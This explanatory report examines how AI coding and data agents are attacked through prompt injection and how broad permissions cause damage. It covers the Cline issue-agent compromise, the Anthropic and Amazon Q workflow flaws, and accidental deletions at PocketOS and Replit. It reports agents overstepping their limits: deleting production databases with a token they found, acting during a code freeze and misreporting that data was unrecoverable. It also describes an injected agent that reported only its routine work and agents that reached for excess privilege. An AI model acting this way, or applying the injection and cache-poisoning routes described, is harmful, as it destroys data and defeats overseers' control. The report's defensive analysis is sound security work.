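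In another demonstration, a scheduled agent read the newest support ticket and assigned it a priority. A planted ticket made the agent encrypt every customer's email address with a passphrase the attacker had chosen. The agent then set the ticket's priority as usual and reported only that. On a live system, customers would have been unable to log in by email or reset their passwords.

TrendAI reproduced this attack on six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. All six date from 2025 or earlier, so the same ticket might not work on models from late 2026. But the result does show how much an agent with a very small job could do.

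A database role that let the agent update only the ticket priority column would have prevented the attack. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* cites the encryption as evidence that ordinary database roles are not enough, because the agent had permission to update the customer email column it encrypted. That reasoning is weak, because an agent that sets ticket priorities doesn't need that permission. The article itself recommends restricting the agent's role in almost exactly this way.

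The problem is harder when an agent needs the table that an attacker wants. In TrendAI's remaining demonstration, an agent copied details from customers' passport scans into a database. Hidden text in one scan made the agent add other customers' passport details to the attacker's own record, which the attacker then saw on the page for checking that record. The agent had to read and write the passport table to do its job, so it needed a limit on which customers' rows it could see, not a block on the whole table. TrendAI tried 200 versions of the hidden text on 13 models, and most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some data at least once. This shows that the attack was possible on many models, but not how often it would succeed.

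Commercial systems can have similar weaknesses. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,075 tests on agents that analyse company data, covering four open-source systems and the commercial services Databricks and BigQuery. Every system had at least five of the eight weaknesses the paper identifies. Some of these concern wasted computing power or wrong answers, but two are relevant here. Agents acted on text planted in table cells without checking where it came from. Many agents also connect through one shared account that can read far more than most of their users may, so the database can't distinguish between those users. An employee may then not need to plant any text, and can simply ask the agent for a table that their own account couldn't open.

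### What each database right adds

An attack on a database can expose confidential records, destroy them or make them incorrect. Backups can restore destroyed or altered records if the agent can't reach the backups too, but they can't make stolen information secret again. After a theft, a company can replace its access tokens, though its customers can't easily change their names and dates of birth.

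| Right | What it adds to a loss of secrecy | What it adds to a loss of data |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Exposes everything the role can see, if the attacker has a way to receive it | Nothing |
| Insert | Copies secrets into a record the attacker can open | Adds false records, or planted text for the next agent to read |
| Update | Copies secrets in the same way, or hands over an account by changing its email address | Overwrites any value, in one row or in all of them |
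| Delete | Nothing directly | Removes rows, possibly including traces of the attack |
| Change the schema | Can switch off row-level security on a table | Removes whole tables, and breaks software that depends on them |

Read access is the greatest threat to confidentiality, because an agent without it has no data to leak. The risk depends on who sees the agent's output. An attacker who is talking to a chatbot can read the data in its reply. If a developer is using the agent, the attacker needs another way to get the data, and permission to insert or update rows can provide one.

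Permission to change the schema carries the greatest risk of data loss, since one statement can remove a table and everything in it. Update permission arguably comes next, above delete permission. An agent that can update a whole table can overwrite every value in it, which destroys as much information as deleting the rows. It can also change just a few values, which is harder to detect than deletion. Customers soon complain about missing orders, but a changed bank account number may go unnoticed until a payment goes to the wrong account. Withholding delete permission while allowing updates across whole tables therefore adds little protection. Insert permission carries the least risk of the write permissions because it leaves existing records unchanged.

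A combination of permissions can also allow attacks that no single permission would. In TrendAI's encryption attack, the agent had to add an encryption feature to the database, a schema change, before it could update the email addresses with encrypted versions. TrendAI notes that blocking schema changes would have stopped the attack at that step. But an attacker who wanted to destroy the addresses rather than ransom them would have needed only permission to update them.

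Encrypted data may also be recoverable. PostgreSQL keeps a log of recent changes, and TrendAI writes that investigators might find the passphrase in it. Managed database services typically keep this log for several days, but a busy self-hosted database with default settings may discard it within minutes or hours.

### Has an outside attacker destroyed a production database this way?

No public case appears to show an outside attacker destroying a production database through prompt injection. The published examples are demonstrations that researchers and security companies ran on their own systems. Some accounts make this easy to miss. Park introduces Trend Micro's series with a scenario about leaked production tokens and calls it "not hypothetical", but TrendAI later refers to the attacks as simulated.

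The closest example of outright destruction is also a demonstration. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a test by Eve Security in which a developer asked Cursor to do the work described in a ticket. The agent loaded a "skill", a reusable file of instructions for handling tickets, and one of those instructions led it to delete a table of insurance claims. The team had installed the file containing the harmful text, so a real attacker would first have had to get it into the team's tools, which is harder than filing a support ticket. Eve Security sells a product meant to stop such attacks.

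Agents have destroyed production databases by mistake. In April 2026, one deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a rental software company, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). No attacker was involved, but the case shows that some companies give agents enough power to do such damage.

There may be no known attacks partly because they would be hard to recognise. TrendAI points out that a database's audit log would record the damage under the agent's account, not under the name of the person who wrote the ticket. Unless a company also records what the agent read before it acted, a deletion caused by an attacker could look like the agent's own mistake.

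## How can injected text reach a server shell?

Injected text reaches a server shell when an agent that can run commands on the server reads it. The attacker needs no account on the server because the agent runs the commands under its own account. The best-documented case involves Cline, which makes a coding agent. In December 2025, Cline gave a second agent a shell and let it read messages from the public. In February 2026, someone used a stolen Cline credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's software.

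### Why a shell is unlike other tools

A developer can usually tell from an ordinary tool's description what it allows, but a shell can start almost any program, including one the agent has just downloaded or written. The operating system checks only what the agent's account may do, so giving an agent a shell gives it access to every file, program and network connection that the account can reach.

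A shell almost completely removes the first of the four limits on a tool call, because its functions cover nearly everything the machine can do. It also weakens the limit set by the credential, because the agent can use any credential it can find on the machine through its account. The agent program can still block particular commands, but if it allows even one general-purpose program, this works no better than the allow rules on developers' own machines.

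A shell also runs code that the model has never read. When an agent installs a software package, the package's set-up program may start immediately. Even a careful model that checks whether the installation looks reasonable can miss harmful code in that program.

Agents often get server shells in CI workflows, which are automated jobs that build, test or release software when something happens in a code repository. GitHub runs such jobs through GitHub Actions, usually on a temporary machine that it discards afterwards. Nobody watches the jobs run, so nobody can answer an approval prompt. Discarding the machine removes any damage to it, but a job can also share things with other jobs, and those outlast the machine.

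### The Cline case

Cline develops its agent in public on GitHub, where users open issues to report bugs or ask for features. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), on 21 December 2025 the company added a CI workflow in which Claude, with access to a shell, analysed each new issue. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue.

Khan (2026), the security researcher who found the weakness, lists the agent's other tools in *Clinejection*, including tools for writing and editing files and fetching web pages. Sorting issues requires very few of these. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and making the necessary GitHub calls. Removing only the file-writing tools would have changed little, since a shell can write files too.

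Cline had kept some of the job's permissions narrow.

| Resource | Permission | What a deceived agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| The job's machine | Shell, file and web tools | Run almost any program |
| Cline's source code | Read only | Copy it, but not change it |
| GitHub issues | Write | Alter or answer issues |
| Anthropic API key | Available to the job | Use Claude at Cline's expense |
| Build cache | Read and write, without appearing in the job's settings | Change files that other jobs would load |

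The read-only token worked as intended, and Cline found no unauthorised change to its source code. The damage came through the cache, where jobs store files such as software libraries so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. Cline's release job, which published a test version of the software every night, loaded its libraries from the same cache and held the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Anyone who controlled the issue agent's shell could put altered files in the cache, and the release job would then run them with access to those credentials.

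The job that published Cline's regular releases did not use the cache, but the nightly credentials could publish regular releases too. Khan explains that two of the marketplaces, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie a credential to the publisher and not to a single extension. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, a credential can cover one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and regular versions. Cline later told Khan that regular releases had needed a maintainer's approval. That rule protected the release job, but a thief with the token could publish without running the job.

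Khan reported the weakness through GitHub's private channel on 1 January 2026 and by email. Khan tried three more times, including with a message to Cline's chief executive, but received no substantive reply. On 9 February Khan published the finding, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

The company then replaced the two marketplace tokens correctly, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. Staff checked npm's management page, which did not list the exposed token and so showed no active tokens. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials. Khan forwarded the warning, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked everything.

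On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the right token, so the exposure lasted about eight hours.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), from the security company StepSecurity, reports roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered version. The blog post *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) makes the stronger claim that 4,000 machines were compromised. Automated builds also download packages, so the number of developers' computers affected may be much lower. An excerpt in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts the package's normal traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in an average eight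 hours, so the altered version drew about as many downloads as any other version would have.

Cline says OpenClaw poses no security risk. Likhith considers it dangerous to install without consent, because it runs permanently in the background with access to the terminal and the whole disk, and remains after the user removes Cline. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected versions from before the end of January, and the script installed the newest one. Nobody appears to have reported harm from the release. Still, it installed an agent with shell access for people who hadn't asked for one, and an attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware.

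### How was the token stolen?

Cline confirms that an unauthorised person used its npm token and that the issue agent had exposed this token to theft. It describes how an attacker could have used an issue to reach the token, but does not say that the thief did so. The evidence that the thief took this route comes from outside the company.

Khan noticed that Cline's nightly release jobs had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by a public cache-tampering tool that Khan had written for earlier research. Khan called it "unclear" whether the intruder had come in through the issue agent, though this was the most obvious path.

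*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides stronger evidence, found by searching a public archive of GitHub activity. On 28 January, an unknown account opened an issue containing injected instructions, which was later deleted. The text closely followed tests that Khan had run on a public copy of Cline's repository, so a stranger could have found the method there almost two weeks before Khan published it. By 28 January, Cline had had Khan's private report for nearly four weeks.

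The injected issue, the failed jobs, the anonymous email and the release fit together well, but none of them shows the token leaving Cline's systems. Bargury dates the credential compromise to the minute the issue appeared, which is too precise because the archive shows only that someone opened the issue, not what the agent did after reading it. It is also uncertain whether the same person opened the issue and published the release. Bargury is highly confident that they did, while Khan writes only that it was "presumably" the same actor. Bargury suspects a bug hunter proving a point, partly because the payload was harmless and the same account had just been probing a test repository at another company.

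Injection through the issue agent is the most likely explanation. If so, the Cline attack, unlike the published database attacks, had a real victim. In that case, the intruder may also have held working credentials for a week or more before 9 February for the Cline editor extension, which had about five million installs. Cline compared every release from the period with its source code and found no other unauthorised version.

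Cline concluded that giving a model a shell in a job that reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This was nearly literally true in Khan's tests, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted code every time. An attacker would probably need more attempts against a newer model, but each attempt only requires opening an issue, which is free.

### The cache as a hidden permission

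A developer reviewing the settings of Cline's issue job would have seen read access to code and write access to issues, but nothing about the cache. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* (2026) explains that GitHub's workflow permission settings did not cover the cache, so even a job marked read-only could write to it. Cline adds that a job had this access even if it didn't use the cache.

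The weakness also exists in automated jobs that don't use AI. In May 2026 an attacker exploited it against TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, by submitting a code change that an ordinary automated job processed. Khan makes the same point about the attack on Cline, which used only well-known techniques. The agent made the first step easier because an outsider could write a message instead of having to get code into a job or take over a maintainer's account.

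GitHub removed the hidden permission in June 2026. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that an outsider can trigger now gets read-only access to the main branch's cache, whereas every job used to get write access. The new rule would have covered Cline's issue job. It has the small drawback that some projects now need a separate, trusted job to save files to the cache. The change also does not restrict the shell, so a deceived agent could still misuse any credential on its own machine.

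Cline had already removed the issue agent and said that any future automation of this kind would be read-only, with no shell. Its jobs that hold publishing credentials no longer use the cache. For npm, it now uses only trusted publishing, in which the registry checks the identity of the release job instead of accepting a long-lived token. Likhith found that Cline's earlier legitimate releases had already used this method. If so, regular releases no longer needed the stolen token. Cline also now tests whether a revoked credential has stopped working, instead of trusting a management page.

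OpenAI had a similar agent in its public Codex repository. In November 2026, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) reported that an outsider could use the agent to reach the release process. *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026) points out that the researchers did not demonstrate the complete attack under OpenAI's actual settings. OpenAI has replaced the agent with a model call that can't run commands.

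### Anthropic's workflow for GitHub

Cline built its issue agent on a ready-made workflow from Anthropic that runs Claude Code on GitHub. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026), a study from the security company GMO Flatt, reports serious permission problems in the workflow itself. By default, the workflow could read and write a project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

Anthropic's main protection was a rule that only people with write access to a repository could start the agent. The rule exempted GitHub Apps, which are programs that act on GitHub under their own identity. But anyone can create an app, and it can open an issue in a public repository where no administrator has installed it. An outsider could therefore start the agent through their own app.

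Anthropic's issue-sorting agent had a much shorter list of tools than Cline's. It could list labels and search, read and update issues. However, Claude Code also runs certain file-reading commands without approval, and RyotaK used these to obtain credentials from the agent's running process. Because the agent could update issues, it could publish the credentials where an attacker could read them, much as the agent in the Supabase demonstration copied tokens into a support ticket. An attacker could then use the credentials to obtain a token that allowed changes to the repository's code.

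The agent thus had no general shell, and the two permissions that mattered looked harmless. The potential damage was also wider than in Cline's case, because Anthropic ran a similar agent in the repository that holds the workflow. An attacker could have altered the workflow and reached every project that used it.

RyotaK's other finding concerned a setting that opens the agent to every GitHub user, which Cline had used. Anthropic warned in its documentation that the setting was risky and advised combining it only with very limited permissions, such as write access to issues. But Anthropic's official example used the setting, and many projects copied the example. RyotaK also disputes that write access to issues is very limited, because it allows changes to other people's issues. An attacker who gained this access could alter a trusted user's issue before a more powerful agent read it. That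 agent would accept the altered text because a trusted user had created the issue.

Anthropic closed the app loophole in January 2026, four days after RyotaK reported it. Fixing the remaining problems took several rounds, until April, and RyotaK found ways around some of the fixes. The workflow now rejects apps by default and ignores issues edited after the job was triggered. The agent no longer publishes a summary of its work by default, because the summary could leak secrets. Programs that Claude Code starts no longer receive credentials in their environment.

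RyotaK still advises against opening the agent to everyone, even with few permissions, and mentions having reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run arbitrary commands. Some or all may since have been fixed, but the number found suggests that sorting commands into safe and unsafe is a weak substitute for keeping credentials off the machine.

### Amazon Q: instructions delivered with the software

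In the Cline case, an attacker probably used injected text to obtain the credential for publishing software. In an attack on Amazon seven months earlier, the attacker first obtained a credential by ordinary means and then used it to put instructions for an agent into a release.

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that AWS offers as a VS Code extension. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's automated build system had an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token. An outsider used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and version 1.84.0 included it automatically. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July 2025 and the release to 17 July. Amazon discovered the problem on 23 July, after warnings from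 researchers. The planted text told the assistant to wipe the user's files and cloud resources, so it relied on the assistant's command access on customers' own computers.

The attacker did not have to fool an agent to get the token. In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) explained that an outsider could propose a code change, which the build system might then build automatically. A build runs the contributor's code, and that code could extract the token from the machine's memory. As with Cline's agent, anyone who can run code in a job can reach whatever the job can reach. The token's write access let the outsider change the product, whereas a read-only token would have been of little use because the repository was already public.

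AWS found that the malicious code had reached customers but failed to run because of a syntax error. GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a public vulnerability record, calls the script "inert". The attacker's mistake, rather than any permission limit, protected customers.

AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a corrected version. It also made it harder for a build to read credentials from memory. It advised customers to stop automatically building code from people they don't trust and to revoke write permissions that aren't absolutely necessary.

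Restricting who can start a build can also fail. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (January 2026) disclosed that four other public AWS repositories had filters that were meant to admit only trusted accounts but matched account numbers too loosely. An outsider who obtained a suitable number could have gained administrative permissions over the repositories.

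## What damage do broad permissions do without an attacker?

An agent with broad permissions can destroy a production database by mistake, as happened in the two best-known cases, at Replit in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026. Neither case involved prompt injection, but an attacker who gained control of such an agent could delete the same data on purpose.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. The agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed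 in Writing*.

The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. With a single call to Railway, it deleted the volume that held the production database, along with the volume's backups, in nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits the sequence of events.

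PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete storage. In Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the token covered everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within it. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

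Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited by environment or by operation. Railway's list of token types includes tokens limited by environment, but it mostly supports the complaint about operations, since only the log-in system for third-party apps offers finer permissions. A token limited to staging therefore could not have deleted PocketOS's production volume, though a token for its production project might still have been able to.

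All four limits on a tool call failed here. The agent could send requests to any web address, Cursor did not stop this one, the token covered the whole account, and Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive actions, but these could not block the call. Information Age reports that when critics said PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". In practice, giving access and leaving it to be found are hard to separate, since the agent could read the file that held the token.

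Crane and Abdelwahab, who speak for the two companies involved, both describe a Railway token and one deletion call, which also removed the backups. Some later accounts get the credential wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key, deleted the database and then went looking for the backups.

Crane's post also gives an outdated account of the data loss. When he wrote it, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data from its off-site disaster-recovery copies. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two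 had made contact.

PocketOS could not have counted on this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, was immediate and permanent. Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo the same action. The safeguard therefore covered the website, which a person would normally use, but not the API, which an agent was likely to use. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

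### Replit

Replit runs a service on which people build software by instructing an agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted the production database of one user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent then said the data could not be restored. Lemkin ignored this and got the data back, as Vanlightly recounts in a blog post.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, according to Fortune (2025). The company also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a planning-only mode that would let users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

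### Mistaking live data for a copy

Agents running newer models still make such mistakes. In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems with the database's structure. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes what happened, based on the developer's Reddit post. The agent used Prisma, a program for managing database structure, to compare two versions of the design. Prisma needs a scratch database for this and empties it first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database, so Prisma emptied that instead.

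Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. It then began rebuilding them from an outdated design, so it did not recreate two of them. The agent noticed the damage within minutes and told the developer. Backups and other sources held much of the lost content, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site.

A rule against delete commands would probably have missed this, because the agent asked for a comparison. A person reading an approval prompt could have missed it too. A database role without permission to remove tables would have stopped it, whatever the command looked like. The job required the agent to change a database's structure, but it could have done that on a test copy.

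In September 2026 another developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The evidence is thin, since TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared. But the reported error resembles those at PocketOS and on the Supabase site, where the agent also mistook live data for something it could safely delete and its permissions allowed it to delete both.

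People can also blame an agent too quickly. In October 2026, sources told a Swedish newspaper that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a television series. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor".

### Accidents in lists of attacks

Security articles often put these accidents next to attacks. The identity-software company Curity lists PocketOS and Replit among five "security incidents & vulnerabilities", alongside prompt-injection flaws in GitHub and Salesforce products. Curity doesn't claim that anyone attacked PocketOS or Replit, but a reader could easily infer this. *Designing Safe Agent Permissions* (Ugochukwu, 2026) is clearer, stating that the PocketOS case involved no attacker, stolen credentials or injection.

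The PocketOS case is good evidence that no safeguard outside the model would have stopped a deletion, but it doesn't show that an outsider could have made the agent attempt one.

Accidents seem to make up a large share of the public record. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study from the data-security company Cyera, started from 7,246 public reports of AI incidents and kept 344 that concerned businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system did harm with no attacker involved. The study counts 65 cases of deletion or destroyed code, nearly all caused by coding agents that could run destructive commands without a confirmation step.

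These counts are rough. A chart in the same study gives 69 deletions instead of 65, and its three main categories add up to 218 cases, not 188. Some cases involve stalled robotaxis or badly configured databases, which have little to do with an agent's permissions. A deleted database is also easier to notice and report than a quiet theft, so the public record probably overstates how much of the harm is accidental.

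### How often do agents choose more power than they need?

At PocketOS, the agent hit an error and used a credential far more powerful than its task required. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test how often agents use more privilege than a task requires. They built 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, coding and healthcare. Each scenario gave the agent a request and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high. For a question about a user's calendar, for example, one tool might read only the calendar while another could also reach email and files.

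Each of the six tools could complete the task alone. Two language models checked this for every tool, and human reviewers then discarded scenarios in which a low-privilege tool could not complete the task. Without these checks, an agent might have had a good reason to pick a higher-privilege tool.

The agent had up to five turns. The simulation made low-privilege tools fail with temporary faults that had nothing to do with permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent could then retry, switch to another low-privilege tool or move to a high-privilege one. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if a low-privilege tool remained untried:

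over-privileged rate = scenarios with at least one such choice ÷ all scenarios

Six of the 11 models had rates above 30%, and three had rates below 10%. The models differed widely on database and infrastructure tasks.

| Model | Database tasks | Infrastructure tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.3% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 26.5% | 46.4% |
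| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.2 chose high-privilege tools much more often after low-privilege tools failed. It started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, or about 1%. It switched to a high-privilege tool after one failed attempt with a low-privilege tool in 13 more scenarios, and after two failed attempts in another 35. In total, it chose a high-privilege tool in 53 scenarios, or nearly 10%, and about nine-tenths of those choices followed a failure.

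Yang and colleagues first tried to change this behaviour by adding security instructions that told the agent to prefer low-privilege tools and to retry at the same privilege level before moving to a higher one. The instructions made the behaviour less frequent, but they helped less once tools began to fail, when the agent needed them most.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help either. After such training, one small model, Ministral-8B, refused 79.5% of the requests in a test of harmful tasks, up from none, but its over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The rate for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because a request to look something up in a calendar is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it.

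Training models specifically to avoid excess privilege worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of careful tool choice. They then used reinforcement learning, with the highest reward for finishing a task with low-privilege tools and the heaviest penalty for using a high-privilege tool before trying any other. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B used excess privilege fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Two smaller models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, and all three kept at least 95% of their scores on general tests.

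Real accident rates may differ from these because the agents worked with simulated tools, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The simulation also offered the powerful tools openly, whereas the PocketOS agent had to search for its token. Even a low rate is only limited reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best in the table, but Opus 4.6, a larger model from the same family, deleted PocketOS's database.

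The pattern resembles the way server administrators widen access until a permission error goes away. The agents in the simulation had less justification, since a lost connection does not suggest a permissions problem. The human habit and the agent's behaviour combined at PocketOS, where someone created an account-wide token because that was the easiest way to manage domains, and an agent later used it to get past an error.

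### What would an attacker do differently?

An attacker can choose what to damage, whereas the target in an accident depends on the agent's mistake. Someone controlling the PocketOS agent could have used the same token against anything else in the company's Railway account, and might have copied customer data before deleting it. An attacker also has reason to hide the damage. In TrendAI's encryption demonstration, the deceived agent reported only its routine work, while the agent that reset the Supabase tables told the developer what it had done.

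An attacker can also keep trying. If an injection has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, someone who files a hundred support tickets has about a 63% chance of at least one success. They can then try the same text on other companies with the same set-up. Accidents also recur, because many customers share the same defaults, but nobody is trying to make them more effective.

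Some remedies work against both, because they don't depend on why the agent made a call.

| Remedy | Against an accident | Against an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Credential for staging only | Keeps a mistake away from production | Keeps the attacker away from production |
| Delayed deletion | Leaves time to undo the mistake | Leaves time to undo deletion, but not theft |
| Training or instructions to use low privileges | Makes mistakes rarer | Helps less, because the attacker can write text to overcome it |
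| Scanning for injected text | Does nothing, as there is none to find | Stops some attempts |

Requiring confirmation before irreversible actions helps against both overreach and prompt injection, provided the agent can't give the confirmation itself and the person can tell what the action will do. An automatic check like Anthropic's can also look for both. Keeping backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them limits the loss in either case.

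Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would have spared PocketOS a weekend of disruption, because Crane noticed the deletion almost at once and could have undone it. The delay protects less against someone who quietly alters records, because there is no deletion to undo.

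## How often do injected instructions get past the model, the human reviewer and the automatic check?

The newest models rarely follow injected instructions in published tests, but an attacker who can try many times may still succeed. When a model does follow one, it requests a harmful tool call. Depending on the agent's settings, a person may have to approve the call, an automatic check may review it, or, in bypass mode, it runs without review. In an experiment comparing the two kinds of review, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands and the automatic check stopped about nine in ten. Most of these measurements come from the companies that sell the agents or from firms they paid.

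### How often does an injection deceive the model?

The test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026 covered OpenAI's Codex as well as Claude Code. Trajectory Labs used 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if, outside the test, it would have led to irreversible harm such as stolen data, financial fraud or credential phishing. Anthropic published these results:

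| Agent and model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Automatic check on | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic check on | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access, its equivalent of bypass mode | 19.03% |

The choice of model mattered more than the check. Claude models without a check resisted far more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. The check cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42 out of 720, but almost no attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without one. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and at that rate 2,160 attempts would produce no successes about 14% of the time by chance. The test is therefore good evidence that the Claude models resist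 injection, but weak evidence that Claude Code's check adds to that resistance.

Three things make the comparison between the companies less certain. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of its check about a week before Anthropic published the results. The attacks had also been tuned to fool an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which could have favoured either company. Attacks that fool one Claude model may transfer more easily to its relatives, but Anthropic may also have trained its newer models against the kind of attack that fooled the older one.

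The attacks were tuned on an older model, so none were designed for the models tested. A real attacker can target one product and keep adjusting. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, and that Anthropic considers the behaviour to be working as designed. Both results can be right, because one comes from a fixed set of attacks and the other from one researcher's best attack.

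### What can zero successes in 720 attempts show?

Willison quotes an Anthropic employee's suggestion that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The numbers don't support that much confidence. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is:

chance of no success = (1 − p)ⁿ

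If the true success rate were one in 240 attempts, or about 0.4%, 720 attempts would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test can therefore rule out rates above roughly 0.4% for each model, but not lower rates.

Even this limit is too optimistic, because the 720 attempts were not independent but consisted of ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. If a model recognises a planted instruction once, it will probably recognise it the next nine times. If each scenario either always works or never does, ten attempts provide no more information than one. The test then amounts to 72 observations, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 4%. The appropriate limit lies between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how much the results vary within a scenario.

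Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic's examples of harm are theft, fraud and phishing, so the result is less informative about an injection that asks an agent to delete a table or change a record.

### How much do repeated attempts help an attacker?

An attacker can repeat an injection cheaply. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

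At the 0.09% rate for Claude models in bypass mode, an attacker has about a 9% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and about a 59% chance in 1,000. At the 5.83% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol with its check on, the chance is 45% in ten attempts and 95% in 50.

These figures assume that each attempt is independent of the others. Several tests of Claude models show how far off this assumption is, because they reported success rates for both single and repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat took its figures for Opus 4.6 from the model's system card, the report that Anthropic publishes with each new model. The Japanese site TechFeed gives results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on a newer benchmark, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and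 American governments' AI testing institutes.

| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
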